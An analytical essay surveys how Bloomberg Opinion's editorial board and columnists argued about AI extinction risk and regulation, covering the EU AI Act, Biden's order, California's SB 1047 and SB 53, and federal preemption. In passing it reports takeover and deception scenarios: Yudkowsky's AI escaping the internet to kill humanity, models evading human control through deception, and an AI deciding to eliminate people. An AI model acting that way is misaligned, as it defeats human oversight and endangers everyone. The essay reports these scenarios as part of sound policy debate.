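# Bloomberg Opinion's editorial board and columnists on AI risk and regulation

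## Who speaks for Bloomberg Opinion, and which laws were in dispute

Bloomberg Opinion is the commentary section of Bloomberg, the New York financial news and data company. Since 2023 its writers have argued over how dangerous artificial intelligence is and what governments should do about it. They have also disagreed about the rules that the European Union, the White House, Congress and California each tried to write in those years. Only some of what they published represents the outlet's own position.

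### Editorials and columns

When a Bloomberg Opinion editorial calls for a law, it states the outlet's own position. Editorials are bylined "The Editors" instead of naming a writer, and a note that Bloomberg attached to that byline in 2023, which survives on the media database Qwoted, identifies the editors as members of the Bloomberg Opinion editorial board. *Taxing artificial intelligence would be a big mistake*, which Bloomberg Government ran on 29 April 2026 under the label "Editorial", ends with the board's description of its job as publishing "the views of the editors" on national and global affairs.

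Columns are signed and carry a disclaimer. In 2023, a column by Lionel Laurent in the Taipei Times ran with a notice that it "does not necessarily reflect the opinion of the editorial board" or that of Bloomberg LP and its owners, and a column by Thorbecke (2024) had the same wording. By 2026, the notice under Clive Crook's *Humans can decide whether AI kills or creates jobs* still included the word "necessarily" but also described the column as the author's personal views. A columnist may well agree with the board, but readers cannot infer the board's position from the column.

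Five columnists matter most here:

- Niall Ferguson is a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution. According to the World Economic Forum's profile, *Niall Ferguson*, he wrote for Bloomberg Opinion from 2020 to 2024 and then joined The Free Press, so his later work on AI appeared elsewhere.
- Dave Lee has been Bloomberg's US technology columnist since early 2023, according to Lee's own website, after reporting from Silicon Valley for the BBC and covering Amazon for the Financial Times.
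- Lionel Laurent covered digital currencies, the EU and France when the EU was drafting its AI law.
- Catherine Thorbecke, formerly a technology reporter at CNN and ABC News, covers Asian technology. NDTV, the Indian broadcaster, was still carrying Thorbecke's columns on AI in February 2026.
- Clive Crook covers economics, and was earlier deputy editor of the Economist and chief Washington commentator of the Financial Times.

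Crook also sits on the editorial board. A signed Crook column still represents only Crook's views, but when it matches an editorial on economics, the match is weak evidence that the board reached the same view independently, because Crook may have contributed to the editorial.

Several colleagues also write on AI. Parmy Olson was still covering it in November 2026, in *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem*. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote for Bloomberg Opinion for about eight years before moving to The Free Press in April 2025, as Cowen told readers there. Matt Levine writes the finance newsletter Money Stuff.

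### Extinction and nearer harms

Existential risk is the risk that AI kills humanity or permanently ends its control over its own future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Ferguson quoted the passage in a column that BusinessWorld reprinted as *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023). Near-term harms are those already occurring or expected soon, such as deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video), fraud, job losses and financial instability.

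What the law should target depends on which of these a legislator worries about. Take software that sorts job applicants' CVs, which the European Commission gives as an example of a high-risk use. If the worry is unfair rejection, the law should regulate the use by requiring someone to check the data behind the system, keep logs and have a person oversee the decision. The size of the model hardly matters, because small models can discriminate as much as large ones. If the worry is extinction, the CV sorter and almost every other AI product on sale are irrelevant. The law then has to reach the few companies that build frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It also has to reach them early, since a model able to deceive its overseers could be dangerous before it has any customers.

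Catastrophes that fall well short of extinction, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, lie between the two. Much of the American legislation aimed to prevent these. The duties it set out (test the model, guard it against theft, be able to switch it off) would also help against a model that escapes control, so support for such a bill does not show whether a writer expects extinction.

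### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the European Parliament adopted its version in June 2023, before negotiations over the final text began. Columns written at that stage were therefore about a draft. The final law entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its duties were to take effect later, in stages.

The Act sorts AI systems by risk, as the European Commission explains. It bans some practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet. High-risk systems, including those that score exams, score credit or sort CVs, must have a risk assessment, good-quality data, activity logs, documentation, human oversight and adequate cybersecurity before they go on sale. Chatbots must disclose that they are machines. Most AI in use in the EU, including spam filters and video games, faces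 no new rules.

Separate provisions of the Act cover general-purpose models, regardless of their use. Providers must document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable or most widely used models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among these risks.

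In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the law. Negotiators reached a deal in May 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval on 29 June. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's notice, records that the amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, was published on 24 July. It took effect three days later.

The amendment mainly delayed existing duties. Those for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Council's announcement in *Artificial Intelligence*, published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. Those for high-risk AI built into products such as lifts or toys now apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment also banned, from December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

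The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. They had applied since August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them by demanding documents, evaluating models, ordering corrections and imposing fines. Europe can now enforce its rules on loss of control, but the high-risk duties will not apply to an employer's CV-sorting software for another year. Some protections against more immediate harms also took effect on schedule, including the labelling of deepfakes, although providers have until 2 December 2026 to put the technical marking of AI-generated content in place.

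### President Biden's executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), opens with more immediate harms such as fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation and the displacement of workers. But its strictest requirements for private companies concerned what it called dual-use foundation models. These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws on a large scale, and evading human control through deception.

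Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, to have the commerce secretary require reports from anyone developing such a model. Companies had to disclose their training plans, who held the finished model's parameters, how they protected those parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

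Until the secretary set a better definition, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report. A cluster at that threshold, running at full capacity, would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The provisions required disclosure but created no licence, so a company that reported alarming results did not need permission to continue.

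Because the order rested on presidential authority, the next president could cancel it acting alone. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 orders and memoranda he revoked together. Another order that month, published in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order.

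### California's two bills

SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have turned disclosure into legal duties. According to the bill's text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a "covered model" had to take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the same figure Biden used, and cost more than $100 million. As computing grew cheaper, a small company could therefore pass the first threshold without triggering the law. Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *Guide to SB 1047* that a developer who adapted an existing covered model came under the bill only after spending $10 million on the extra training.

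The bill's "critical harms" included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The bill required developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling such harms. This is the ordinary standard of negligence law, and a court would have asked whether the company took the precautions that a sensible developer would take. As Mowshowitz stressed, developers would not have had to prove a model safe or prevent every harm.

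Before training began, a developer needed a written safety and security protocol and the ability to carry out a prompt "full shutdown". According to the bill's digest on CalMatters' legislative database, the developer also had to keep an unredacted copy of the protocol for as long as the model was available plus five years, and give the state attorney general access to it. The bill also required risk assessments, safeguards and outside audits.

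The shutdown clause alarmed people who publish models for anyone to download, because nobody can switch off a copy on a stranger's computer. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly said the duty covered only models the developer controlled, and called the bill's requirements "not onerous". That limit addresses the fear of a compulsory kill switch, but it also means the duty would not apply to copies of a dangerous model that had already spread.

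The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He was in effect arguing for regulating how AI is used.

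A later analysis for the California State Assembly, looking back at the bill, quoted a warning that acting on limited evidence might produce useless measures, while waiting for better evidence might leave lawmakers too late to act. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law relies mainly on disclosure. It applies to developers of models above the same 10²⁶ threshold, with its heaviest duties on those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and release a report with each new frontier model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers and sets fines of up to $1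 million per violation. It omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement, compulsory audits and general duty of reasonable care.

### The federal attempts at preemption

Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. The Senate's version made the ban a condition of receiving federal broadband money. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, and the budget became law without it. If the House version had become law, California could have passed SB 53 but not enforced it.

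Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass preemption, this time through the annual defence bill, but failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. States on that list risked losing some broadband funding. Because an executive order cannot repeal state laws, Trump also asked advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

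The White House published the resulting framework in March 2026. It recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose undue burdens and replace them with a national standard, while leaving states free to enforce general laws that protect children. The recommendations had no legal force. By June 2026, Ferguson noted in the Hoover Institution working paper *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the federal government had resisted the states' initiatives and passed the responsibility to Congress.

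## 2023 to 2024: extinction warnings and the first AI laws

When Ferguson wrote about extinction in April 2023, the EU AI Act was still a draft, and neither Biden's order nor SB 1047 existed. People were debating whether to stop building more powerful AI altogether. Ferguson thought that the danger was real and that nobody would stop. Laurent and Thorbecke wrote later, when there were bills to assess, and their columns dealt more with regulation than with extinction.

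### Ferguson's "aliens" column

Ferguson began with Yudkowsky's prediction in Time that a superhumanly smart AI would kill everyone. According to the half of the column that BusinessWorld reprinted, Yudkowsky expected that such an AI would not do what people wanted or care about them. It could escape the internet and "build artificial life forms", which Ferguson took to mean biological warfare against humanity. Yudkowsky therefore wanted a complete, worldwide moratorium on developing AI.

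An open letter published at about the same time, signed by Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than 15,000 others, asked only for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than the best then available. Ferguson thought Yudkowsky and the signatories made their demands out of the same fear, that superhuman AI would be built with no international rules in place. The only real difference he saw was that Yudkowsky doubted anyone could devise such rules in six months, and Ferguson thought Yudkowsky was almost certainly right.

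Ferguson then compared AI with nuclear and biological weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear research under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, and an arms race followed. Later diplomacy did no more than limit the number of nuclear states and, eventually, shrink the superpowers' arsenals. Soviet research on biological weapons continued even after the convention against them came into force in 1975. Ferguson argued from this record that a six-month pause would achieve little and that a total freeze was about as likely to succeed as the Baruch Plan had been. He added that AI would be harder to stop because private companies did most of the research. By the count he cited, companies had produced 32 significant machine-learning models and universities had produced three.

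All of this concerns whether a moratorium is feasible. Yudkowsky could be right about what happens without a moratorium even if no government would ever agree to one.

The critics Ferguson quotes do little to close that gap. Matt Parlmer, founder of the machine-tool firm GenFab, called Yudkowsky and his allies "hardline anti-AI cultists" who were out of their depth, and said a shutdown would deprive sick people of medical breakthroughs. That would be a real loss, but it would matter little if Yudkowsky's prediction were correct, and the passage Ferguson quotes gives no reason to think it wrong. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of the Atlantic, described using AI to make a children's book for a nine-year-old's birthday, and urged staff to experiment. A harmless experience with GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, is weak evidence about a far more capable machine.

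Cowen made the most useful objection to the open letter. He asked how much anyone would have learned if everyone had agreed in 2006 to suspend social media for six months to think about its harms, which were hardly obvious then and which people still dispute. He also asked whether Chinese companies would observe a pause that American companies accepted. Both points count against the letter, though someone could accept them and still expect extinction.

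Ferguson sided partly with the warning for two reasons. AI's defenders all seemed to be "quite heavily invested" in it, and most of them admitted some risk in building machines smarter than humans. The second reason is stronger because it narrows the dispute to how large the risk is and who should manage it, while the first concerns only motives and settles nothing. Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, wanted society to trust responsible developers, arguing that restraining them would leave the work to worse people. Ferguson was unconvinced. The Center for International Relations and Sustainable Development, a think tank, reprinted an adapted version of the full essay. In it, Ferguson recalls that OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 because its founders thought the technology dangerous. When the computing bills grew, its chief executive, Sam Altman, created a for-profit arm and sold a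 large stake to Microsoft. By then Altman was in a race that he still said he wanted to avoid.

Ferguson grants that most AI is beneficial, citing AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that worked out the structures of about 200 million proteins. He worries about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. He calls them "inhuman intelligence" that people have trained to sound human. The aliens in the column's title come from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, in which a ruthless and more advanced civilisation sets out to invade Earth. Ferguson thinks AI developers are creating a similar alien intelligence here.

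He describes two ways this could lead to catastrophe. A model trained on endless warnings about man-made climate change might conclude that the obvious solution is to get rid of people. Or the models' ability to mimic humans might drive people "individually insane and collectively into civil war". He later plays down the first scenario, writing that GPT-5 would not so much "decide" to wipe humanity out as give people a tool to tear themselves apart.

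Yudkowsky fears an AI with aims of its own, while Ferguson ends up fearing what people will do with an obedient one. Laws can address the second threat without halting research, for instance by requiring labels on synthetic video or punishing impersonation. Ferguson proposed no such laws and ruled out both the pause and the freeze, so he finished without a policy. His evidence was also slight. He cited a Belgian father of two who killed himself after weeks of talking to a chatbot about climate change, and the part social media played in American politics in 2016. Both suggest that software can influence people badly, but neither comes close to showing that it could set off a civil war.

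In the last lines, Ferguson forecast that people would use GPT-4 in 2024 to "flood the zone" with deepfakes. Ferguson attached no number to the forecast, which makes it hard to score. A count of fakes could confirm the forecast as worded, but the underlying fear was that fakes would derange an electorate. Testing that would require evidence that voters believed the fakes and behaved differently as a result. In the 2026 Hoover paper, Ferguson cites evidence from the journalist John Burn-Murdoch that language models tend to narrow the range of popular opinion, whereas social media tends to polarise it. This evidence does not measure what fake videos did in the 2024 campaign, but it fits poorly with the prediction that language models would set people against each other.

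### From manipulation to an arms race

By the following spring, Ferguson was no longer arguing about extinction. *Is AI Smart Enough to Answer These 6 Questions?* (Ferguson, 2024) asked about the technology's economic future: whether computing would keep getting cheaper, who would profit, whether AI stocks were a bubble, whether machines would match humans, what would happen to jobs, and whether resistance was futile. BQ Prime ran the same column as *Resistance Is Futile, But Maybe Not With AI*.

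Ferguson's discussion of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches generally educated humans at every cognitive task, relies on forecasts from the platform Metaculus. At the start of 2022, its forecasters expected a weak version of AGI in 2042. By March 2024, they expected it in 2026, with superintelligence 28 months later. Ferguson added that even a serious underestimate of the computing power required would not delay AGI for long. If model sizes double every six months, making up a tenfold shortfall takes a little over three doublings, or 19 months by his figure, and making up a hundredfold shortfall takes about three years.

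The arithmetic is roughly right, but it conflicts with Ferguson's argument earlier in the same column that growth in model size must eventually slow to the pace of Moore's Law because training would otherwise become impossibly expensive. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. At that pace, making up a tenfold shortfall would take more than six years, and a hundredfold one about 13. His timeline for AGI should therefore have depended heavily on when the slowdown began, which he did not specify.

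New technology had never caused protracted mass unemployment, but Ferguson thought white-collar employment would probably shrink "right across the board", and that with AGI it might make no sense to employ humans in most roles. He thought workers would struggle to resist, since only 1.3% of those in American financial services belonged to a union. Political resistance had a better chance if the public and elites became alarmed, as they had over human cloning. He cited the Human Cloning Prohibition Act as a law the United States passed in 2003, but it passed only the House of Representatives and never became law, which weakens the precedent. He also expected pressure for limits on deepfakes that impersonate real people, the closest he came in either column to naming an AI law.

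Ferguson wrote those two columns for Bloomberg, but not his later work on AI. In *The Doom Nexus* (Ferguson, 2025), he reviewed Yuval Noah Harari's book *Nexus* on his own Substack. In the review's scathing free opening, he calls Harari, a fellow historian, "a prophet of doom for the Internet Age" and blames shallow scholarship for the book's alarm about AI. Ferguson had earlier compared GPT-4 to an alien invasion, and the opening doesn't show that he has changed his mind, since his targets are the quality of Harari's history and the market for gloomy prophecy.

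The June 2026 paper shows that Ferguson still shared it. He describes two barely controlled races, one among a few American companies and one between the United States and China. He compares the companies to the five Mafia families of *The Godfather*, fighting over a new market while the authorities look on. The federal body that tests AI models has a budget of $10 million, which he says is less than a top laboratory pays one senior researcher.

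Some of the dangers Ferguson lists are economic, including a crash if revenues never justify the spending on data centres. He also takes up the historian Matthew Lowenstein's comparison of humans to horses. The number of farm horses in the United States fell by 92% between the 1910s and 1974, once engines could do their work. Lowenstein argues that a more intelligent species treats a less intelligent one well for as long as it needs it, and that the less intelligent one is ruined soon after the need ends. Ferguson finds it "quite plausible" that he is himself a mid-twentieth-century horse.

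He considers war the most serious danger. Anthropic's model Mythos had found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls. He thinks America would have such a model at least six months before China. Beijing might reasonably fear a crippling cyberattack and act first, most obviously by taking control of the Taiwan Strait and of TSMC, the company that makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. Asserting a right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports could be enough to do this without an invasion.

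Here Ferguson finally proposes policies. He wants the companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, and he wants Washington and Beijing to negotiate an arms control treaty that keeps models at the level of Mythos from spreading. This is more consistent with his 2023 column than it first appears. In that column he gave the Baruch Plan as an example of a ban that failed and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example of partial success, and in 2026 he was asking for something like the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

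Ferguson's argument is weakest on China's motive for signing. He notes that the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up, but argues that China needs to talk now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. A government that suspects its rival of planning an attack might just as easily refuse a treaty that keeps it behind. Ferguson does not explain how either side would check that the other was complying. There is also little time. He reports Anthropic's estimate that open-source developers, foreign programmes and others outside anyone's control would match Mythos within six to 18 months.

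Ferguson ends by warning that unless the races slow down, humanity risks destruction by "an alien intelligence that did not have to invade Earth", a phrase that refers back to the Bloomberg column of 2023. Earlier in the paper, however, he lists the call to halt AI because of extinction among the debate's "extreme positions". He still sees the stakes as he did before and still doubts that anyone would simply stop, but the route to disaster has changed from fake messages that turn citizens on each other to a superpower war over chips and cyberweapons. In a column for The Free Press he gives a similar range of outcomes, from a financial crisis to a frontier model that escalates a cyberwar into a world war, and says no earlier invention could have replaced humans altogether.

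### Laurent on the EU AI Act

Laurent's June 2023 column on the draft Act mentions extinction only once, in a quotation from Dragos Tudorache, one of the two members who steered the law through Parliament. Tudorache said that neither self-regulation nor "running into the woods" for fear that AI might one day wipe out humanity was an option. Laurent agreed that AI was too important to leave without thorough regulation, but asked whether this law would work.

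He liked its transparency rules, which would require chatbot makers to disclose whether they had trained on copyrighted material, deepfakes to carry labels, and developers of generative models to catalogue their data and take responsibility for how people used it. He thought it was right to open up machines that process so much human work, and that doing so would bring more dignity to the handling of data.

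Laurent's main fear was that the law might set the bar too high for innovation and still fail to prevent unpredictable harm. Both problems follow from the draft's method of sorting applications by risk, much as product-safety law does. That method works best when a product has a known purpose, but a general chatbot has thousands, many of which its maker never considered. Laurent gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to write a court motion and gets invented case law. It is unclear whether the lawyer is using the product as intended or misusing it, and who in the chain is responsible. The high-risk category was also broad enough to burden many companies whose systems were harmless. The final Act's separate duties for general-purpose models addressed part of this objection.

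He also expected conflicts with existing law. Italy had already used the EU's data-protection regulation to block ChatGPT temporarily, and copyright disclosure might conflict with the data-mining exceptions Europe had granted when creative industries were less worried about AI.

The larger economic worry was dependence on American technology. According to the Taipei Times version of the column, upfront compliance would cost at least $3 billion, and fines could reach 7% of a company's global revenue. Microsoft could absorb that far more easily than a European start-up. Adobe was already promising to compensate business customers if they were sued for copyright infringement over images from its Firefly tool, which a small rival would find hard to match. Other firms might stay away, as Google's parent had so far done with its chatbot Bard.

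Three years later, Ferguson wrote that Europe really had only one AI company, France's Mistral, whose most advanced model ranked 114th on a leaderboard of language models. This is the dependence that Laurent feared, but its existence is poor evidence that the Act caused it. American firms were far ahead before the law existed, and its rules for high-risk systems have yet to apply.

Laurent wanted more than changes to the law's text. He expected France and others to seek exemptions for smaller businesses, and wanted Europe to build networks linking universities, start-ups and investors. He also wanted countries to coordinate more, and saw promise in the G7's Hiroshima process, an AI forum that could address issues such as intellectual property. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) later made the domestic part of this case more forcefully, arguing that Europe's credibility as a regulator depends on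 an ambitious industrial policy. It also warned that deregulation carried risks for democratic oversight and Europe's technological independence. Laurent's position was close to this, since he wanted a simpler law and more investment but did not ask Europe to drop the law.

### Thorbecke and the scientists' warnings

By September 2024 the United States still had no federal AI law. OpenAI had just released models that it said could "reason" and acknowledged that they raised the risk of someone using AI to make biological weapons. In a column in the Taipei Times, Thorbecke asked why even this had not led to stricter oversight.

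Critics often said that talk of doomsday distracted from copyright infringement, deepfakes and lost jobs. Thorbecke replied that lawmakers had done little about those either. If attention to extinction were preventing action on nearer harms, lawmakers should at least have acted on extinction, and they had not. Thorbecke wanted both narrow laws against known harms and closer work with the industry on guardrails for the "far-off existential dangers".

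Thorbecke answered the usual objection, that rules would hand the lead to China, by pointing out that China was regulating AI too. In 2022 its regulators had issued deepfake rules that required labels on altered content and protected people whose likeness was used without consent. Its courts had ruled in favour of artists and voice actors. Developers of generative AI had to tell the government how they trained their algorithms and pass safety tests, although officials dropped some of the most daunting requirements after companies complained. Chinese AI had advanced rapidly despite these rules and American export controls.

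This is a fair answer to the claim that regulating AI necessarily means losing the race. It does not show that China's rules didn't slow its companies, because nobody knows how fast they would have moved without them. The comparison has other problems, as Thorbecke partly concedes. An autocracy can impose strict rules more easily, and part of the Chinese safety test checks whether a model's answers agree with socialist values, which has nothing to do with biological weapons.

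SB 1047 was then awaiting Newsom's decision. Thorbecke wrote that the bill would hold companies liable for "severe harm" done with their tools, and that opponents had called it "catastrophic" for innovation and a gift to China. She did not endorse the bill, but she rejected their argument outright because technology companies had used it to fend off regulation since long before the AI boom. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill's supporters had included Musk and that newspaper's own editorial board, while Meta, OpenAI and the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi had opposed it. Searches found no Bloomberg editorial on SB 1047, the EU AI Act or Biden's order, and no column by Lee on SB 1047.

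Thorbecke argued that the risk of extinction should be taken seriously because of who was warning about it. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, had met in Italy that month. They said that loss of control or malicious use could "lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity", and proposed a system of global governance. Thorbecke wrote that many people thought they were wrong, but that the risks seemed "too high to entirely write them off". This argument doesn't require an estimate of how likely disaster is, because if everyone could die, even a modest chance that the scientists are right justifies precautions. It is less useful for deciding how strict those precautions should be, which does depend on the odds.

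Thorbecke was more sceptical in a June 2025 column, carried by NDTV, about Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo. Yamakawa argued that since nobody was going to halt AI development, humans should aim to live "in symbiosis" with superintelligent machines, as equal partners protecting each other's well-being. Thorbecke's first response was "Well, kumbaya." But she thought the proposal was timely because the debate on safety had languished since 2023, when hundreds of AI leaders signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

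The clearest change was in how she treated the charge that talk of science-fiction scenarios was a distraction. In 2024 she attributed it to "a chorus of voices" and answered it. In 2025 she made it herself, writing that it was "fair to say" that some of the industry's focus on such scenarios was meant to divert attention from immediate harms. She added that the goal of building "godlike AI" had produced "counter-productive fearmongering", and that nobody knew whether such machines would ever exist. Her practical demands barely changed. She still argued that policymakers could not look away "until it's too late", and that governments and universities had to study large-scale risks independently because the companies selling AI had little reason to publish bad news about it.

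Yamakawa had suggested that Asian cultures would find it easier to see machines as peers. Thorbecke found some support for that in an Ipsos survey in which 25% of Japanese respondents said AI products made them nervous, compared with 64% of Americans. But the survey measures how people feel about current products, and whether symbiosis would last depends on how the machines treat people. Lowenstein's horses are the obvious objection, because their partnership with humans also benefited both sides until humans, the stronger partner, no longer needed it.

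## 2025 to 2026: one federal rule book or many state laws

In 2025, the US debate shifted from what an AI law should contain to which level of government should write it. The editorial board and Lee took opposite sides within two weeks of each other.

### The editorial and the columns

Lee (2025) wrote the first of these columns, *A White House Power Grab on AI Would Be a Huge Mistake*, in November 2025. Lee said the White House was about to "brazenly" ignore the Senate's 99–1 vote by reviving the ban on state AI laws. Lee thought the attempt to add the ban to the defence bill was a long shot and expected Trump to force the measure through by executive order if it failed. Trump signed his order three weeks later. Lee objected that the measure would leave the future of AI, including who benefits from it, to "a few tech power players".

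The history of the ban partly supports Lee. According to Bloomberg's news report *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), the ban had been the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. But the 99–1 margin is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ban put no federal rules in place of the state ones, and a senator could oppose it and still want a national standard.

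Bloomberg's *AI Companies Should Have a Single Rule Book to Follow* (2025) opens with the industry's success. AI had attracted about $150 billion in private investment as of 2024, and Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could add $7 trillion to world output over a decade. The board then asked whether it was wise to put 50 statehouses in charge of such a technology. State lawmakers had introduced about 600 AI bills in 2024, and more in 2025.

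These figures show how much there is to lose, but not that the states were putting it at risk. Investors were putting in large sums even as the number of state bills grew. The board endorses a single rule book in its headline, but in the editorial's free opening it doesn't describe the rules or say whether states should stop legislating until Congress acts. A single rule book could be a demanding safety law or almost no law at all, and Lee's complaint was about the second.

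Six days after the editorial, Lee (2025) criticized David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, in *Big Tech Always Gets Its Way With This White House*. Sacks had defended what the administration called "One Rulebook for AI" by arguing that state laws would stifle innovation and let China race ahead. Lee replied that the White House treated China as a "useful bogeyman" only until American technology companies wanted to sell to it, and suspected that the real policy was "Silicon Valley First". The inconsistency is a good reason to distrust the White House's motives, but it isn't an argument against a single rule book, since someone could want national rules and also oppose sales to China.

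The White House published its framework in March 2026. In *The White House’s AI Plan Is Anything But*, Lee (2026) dismissed it as "concepts of a plan" that would let AI companies carry on with "business as usual". Lee wrote that the only obstacle to the companies' ambitions was the states making their own rules, and that the states should keep doing so.

This reading of the framework is fairly accurate on safety. The trade news site ESG Dive reported that the administration urged Congress to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards rather than create a new body to make AI rules. Its priorities included faster permits for data centres, worker training and the copyright questions raised by model training. Trump's December order had already called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. Little in the framework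 would have required developers of frontier models to change how they worked.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) was more positive about the document, welcoming it as the outline of a preemption law that Congress might pass. Lee exaggerated in calling the states the only obstacle, because the EU's rules for general-purpose models already applied to the same American companies.

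### How many laws, and do they conflict?

Most state AI bills never become law. According to The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy*, a student-newspaper article that opposes leaving AI to the states, lawmakers introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and about 11% became law. That is something over 110 new laws, or about two per state. If a similar share passed in 2024, the 600 bills the board cited produced fewer than 70 laws. Companies may have to track every bill and lobby against some, but they have to comply only with those that pass.

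Even the smaller number is a poor measure of the burden, since it counts a law that sets up a study commission the same as SB 53. The case for a single rule book depends more on whether the laws conflict. If one state required a company to keep a chatbot's logs for five years and another required it to delete them after one, no single product could satisfy both. But if one state only required more testing than another, the company could do the extra testing once and sell the same product everywhere.

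Large companies usually take that second course, according to Gulf Today's *AI needs rules and states can't be forced to wait* (2026). After California passed its consumer privacy law, many of them built their products to meet it rather than make separate versions for the other 49 states. If AI follows the same pattern, companies will face something closer to one rule book than 50, but California will have written it, and people in other states cannot vote in California's elections. That also concentrates power, so people who oppose preemption for that reason have grounds to worry about this outcome too.

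Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, drew the opposite lesson from earlier digital technologies. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks a patchwork of state rules proved costly, confusing and self-defeating for those technologies. In Londono's view, a federal AI law would help consumers and companies only if it overrode state laws. Both accounts could be right, but about different laws, because the privacy example applies only where meeting the strictest standard also satisfies the others.

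The Stanford Review offers less evidence for its larger fears. Banks and pension funds have invested trillions in AI infrastructure, and it warns that fragmented regulation could turn those investments into a financial crisis. It also points out that in 2025 Chinese researchers overtook Americans in papers at NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, after trailing by nearly five to one five years earlier. But China caught up before SB 53 took effect, so state regulation can hardly explain the shift, although later laws might still make things worse.

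Lobbying figures give some support to Lee's worry about corporate influence. More than 3,500 federal lobbyists, a quarter of the total, worked on AI in 2025, according to Gulf Today. Companies also lobby state governments, and a syndicated Bloomberg news report (2025) described them concentrating on bills in New York and California. But a company that wins in California may have to lobby again in New York, while a win in Congress can apply nationwide, so companies have a reason to prefer federal legislation whatever the merits of uniform rules.

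### When Congress has overridden the states

Carnegie Endowment researchers reviewed the recent history of preemption and found that Congress does not usually override state law without putting a federal rule in its place. Federal regulation is most likely when its supporters can strike a deal with an industry that fears a growing number of state requirements more than a single federal rule. Major preemption laws have therefore tended to be bipartisan, and the best time to pass one seems to be after conflicts have emerged.

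The 2025 ban met none of these conditions. It offered no federal replacement, and senators of both parties voted it down. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, objected to the autumn attempt partly because of how Republicans went about it. Bullock thought the division of authority between Washington and the states was too complex to settle all at once, yet Republican leaders were adding a clause to a must-pass bill at the last minute, without publishing the text.

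Given Carnegie's finding, Lee's and the board's positions are closer than their headlines suggest. If companies accept federal regulation mainly to escape state regulation, state laws make a national law possible. By continuing to legislate, as Lee wanted, states would increase the pressure for the single rule book that the board wanted. Stopping states from legislating before a national law passes would remove the companies' main reason to compromise.

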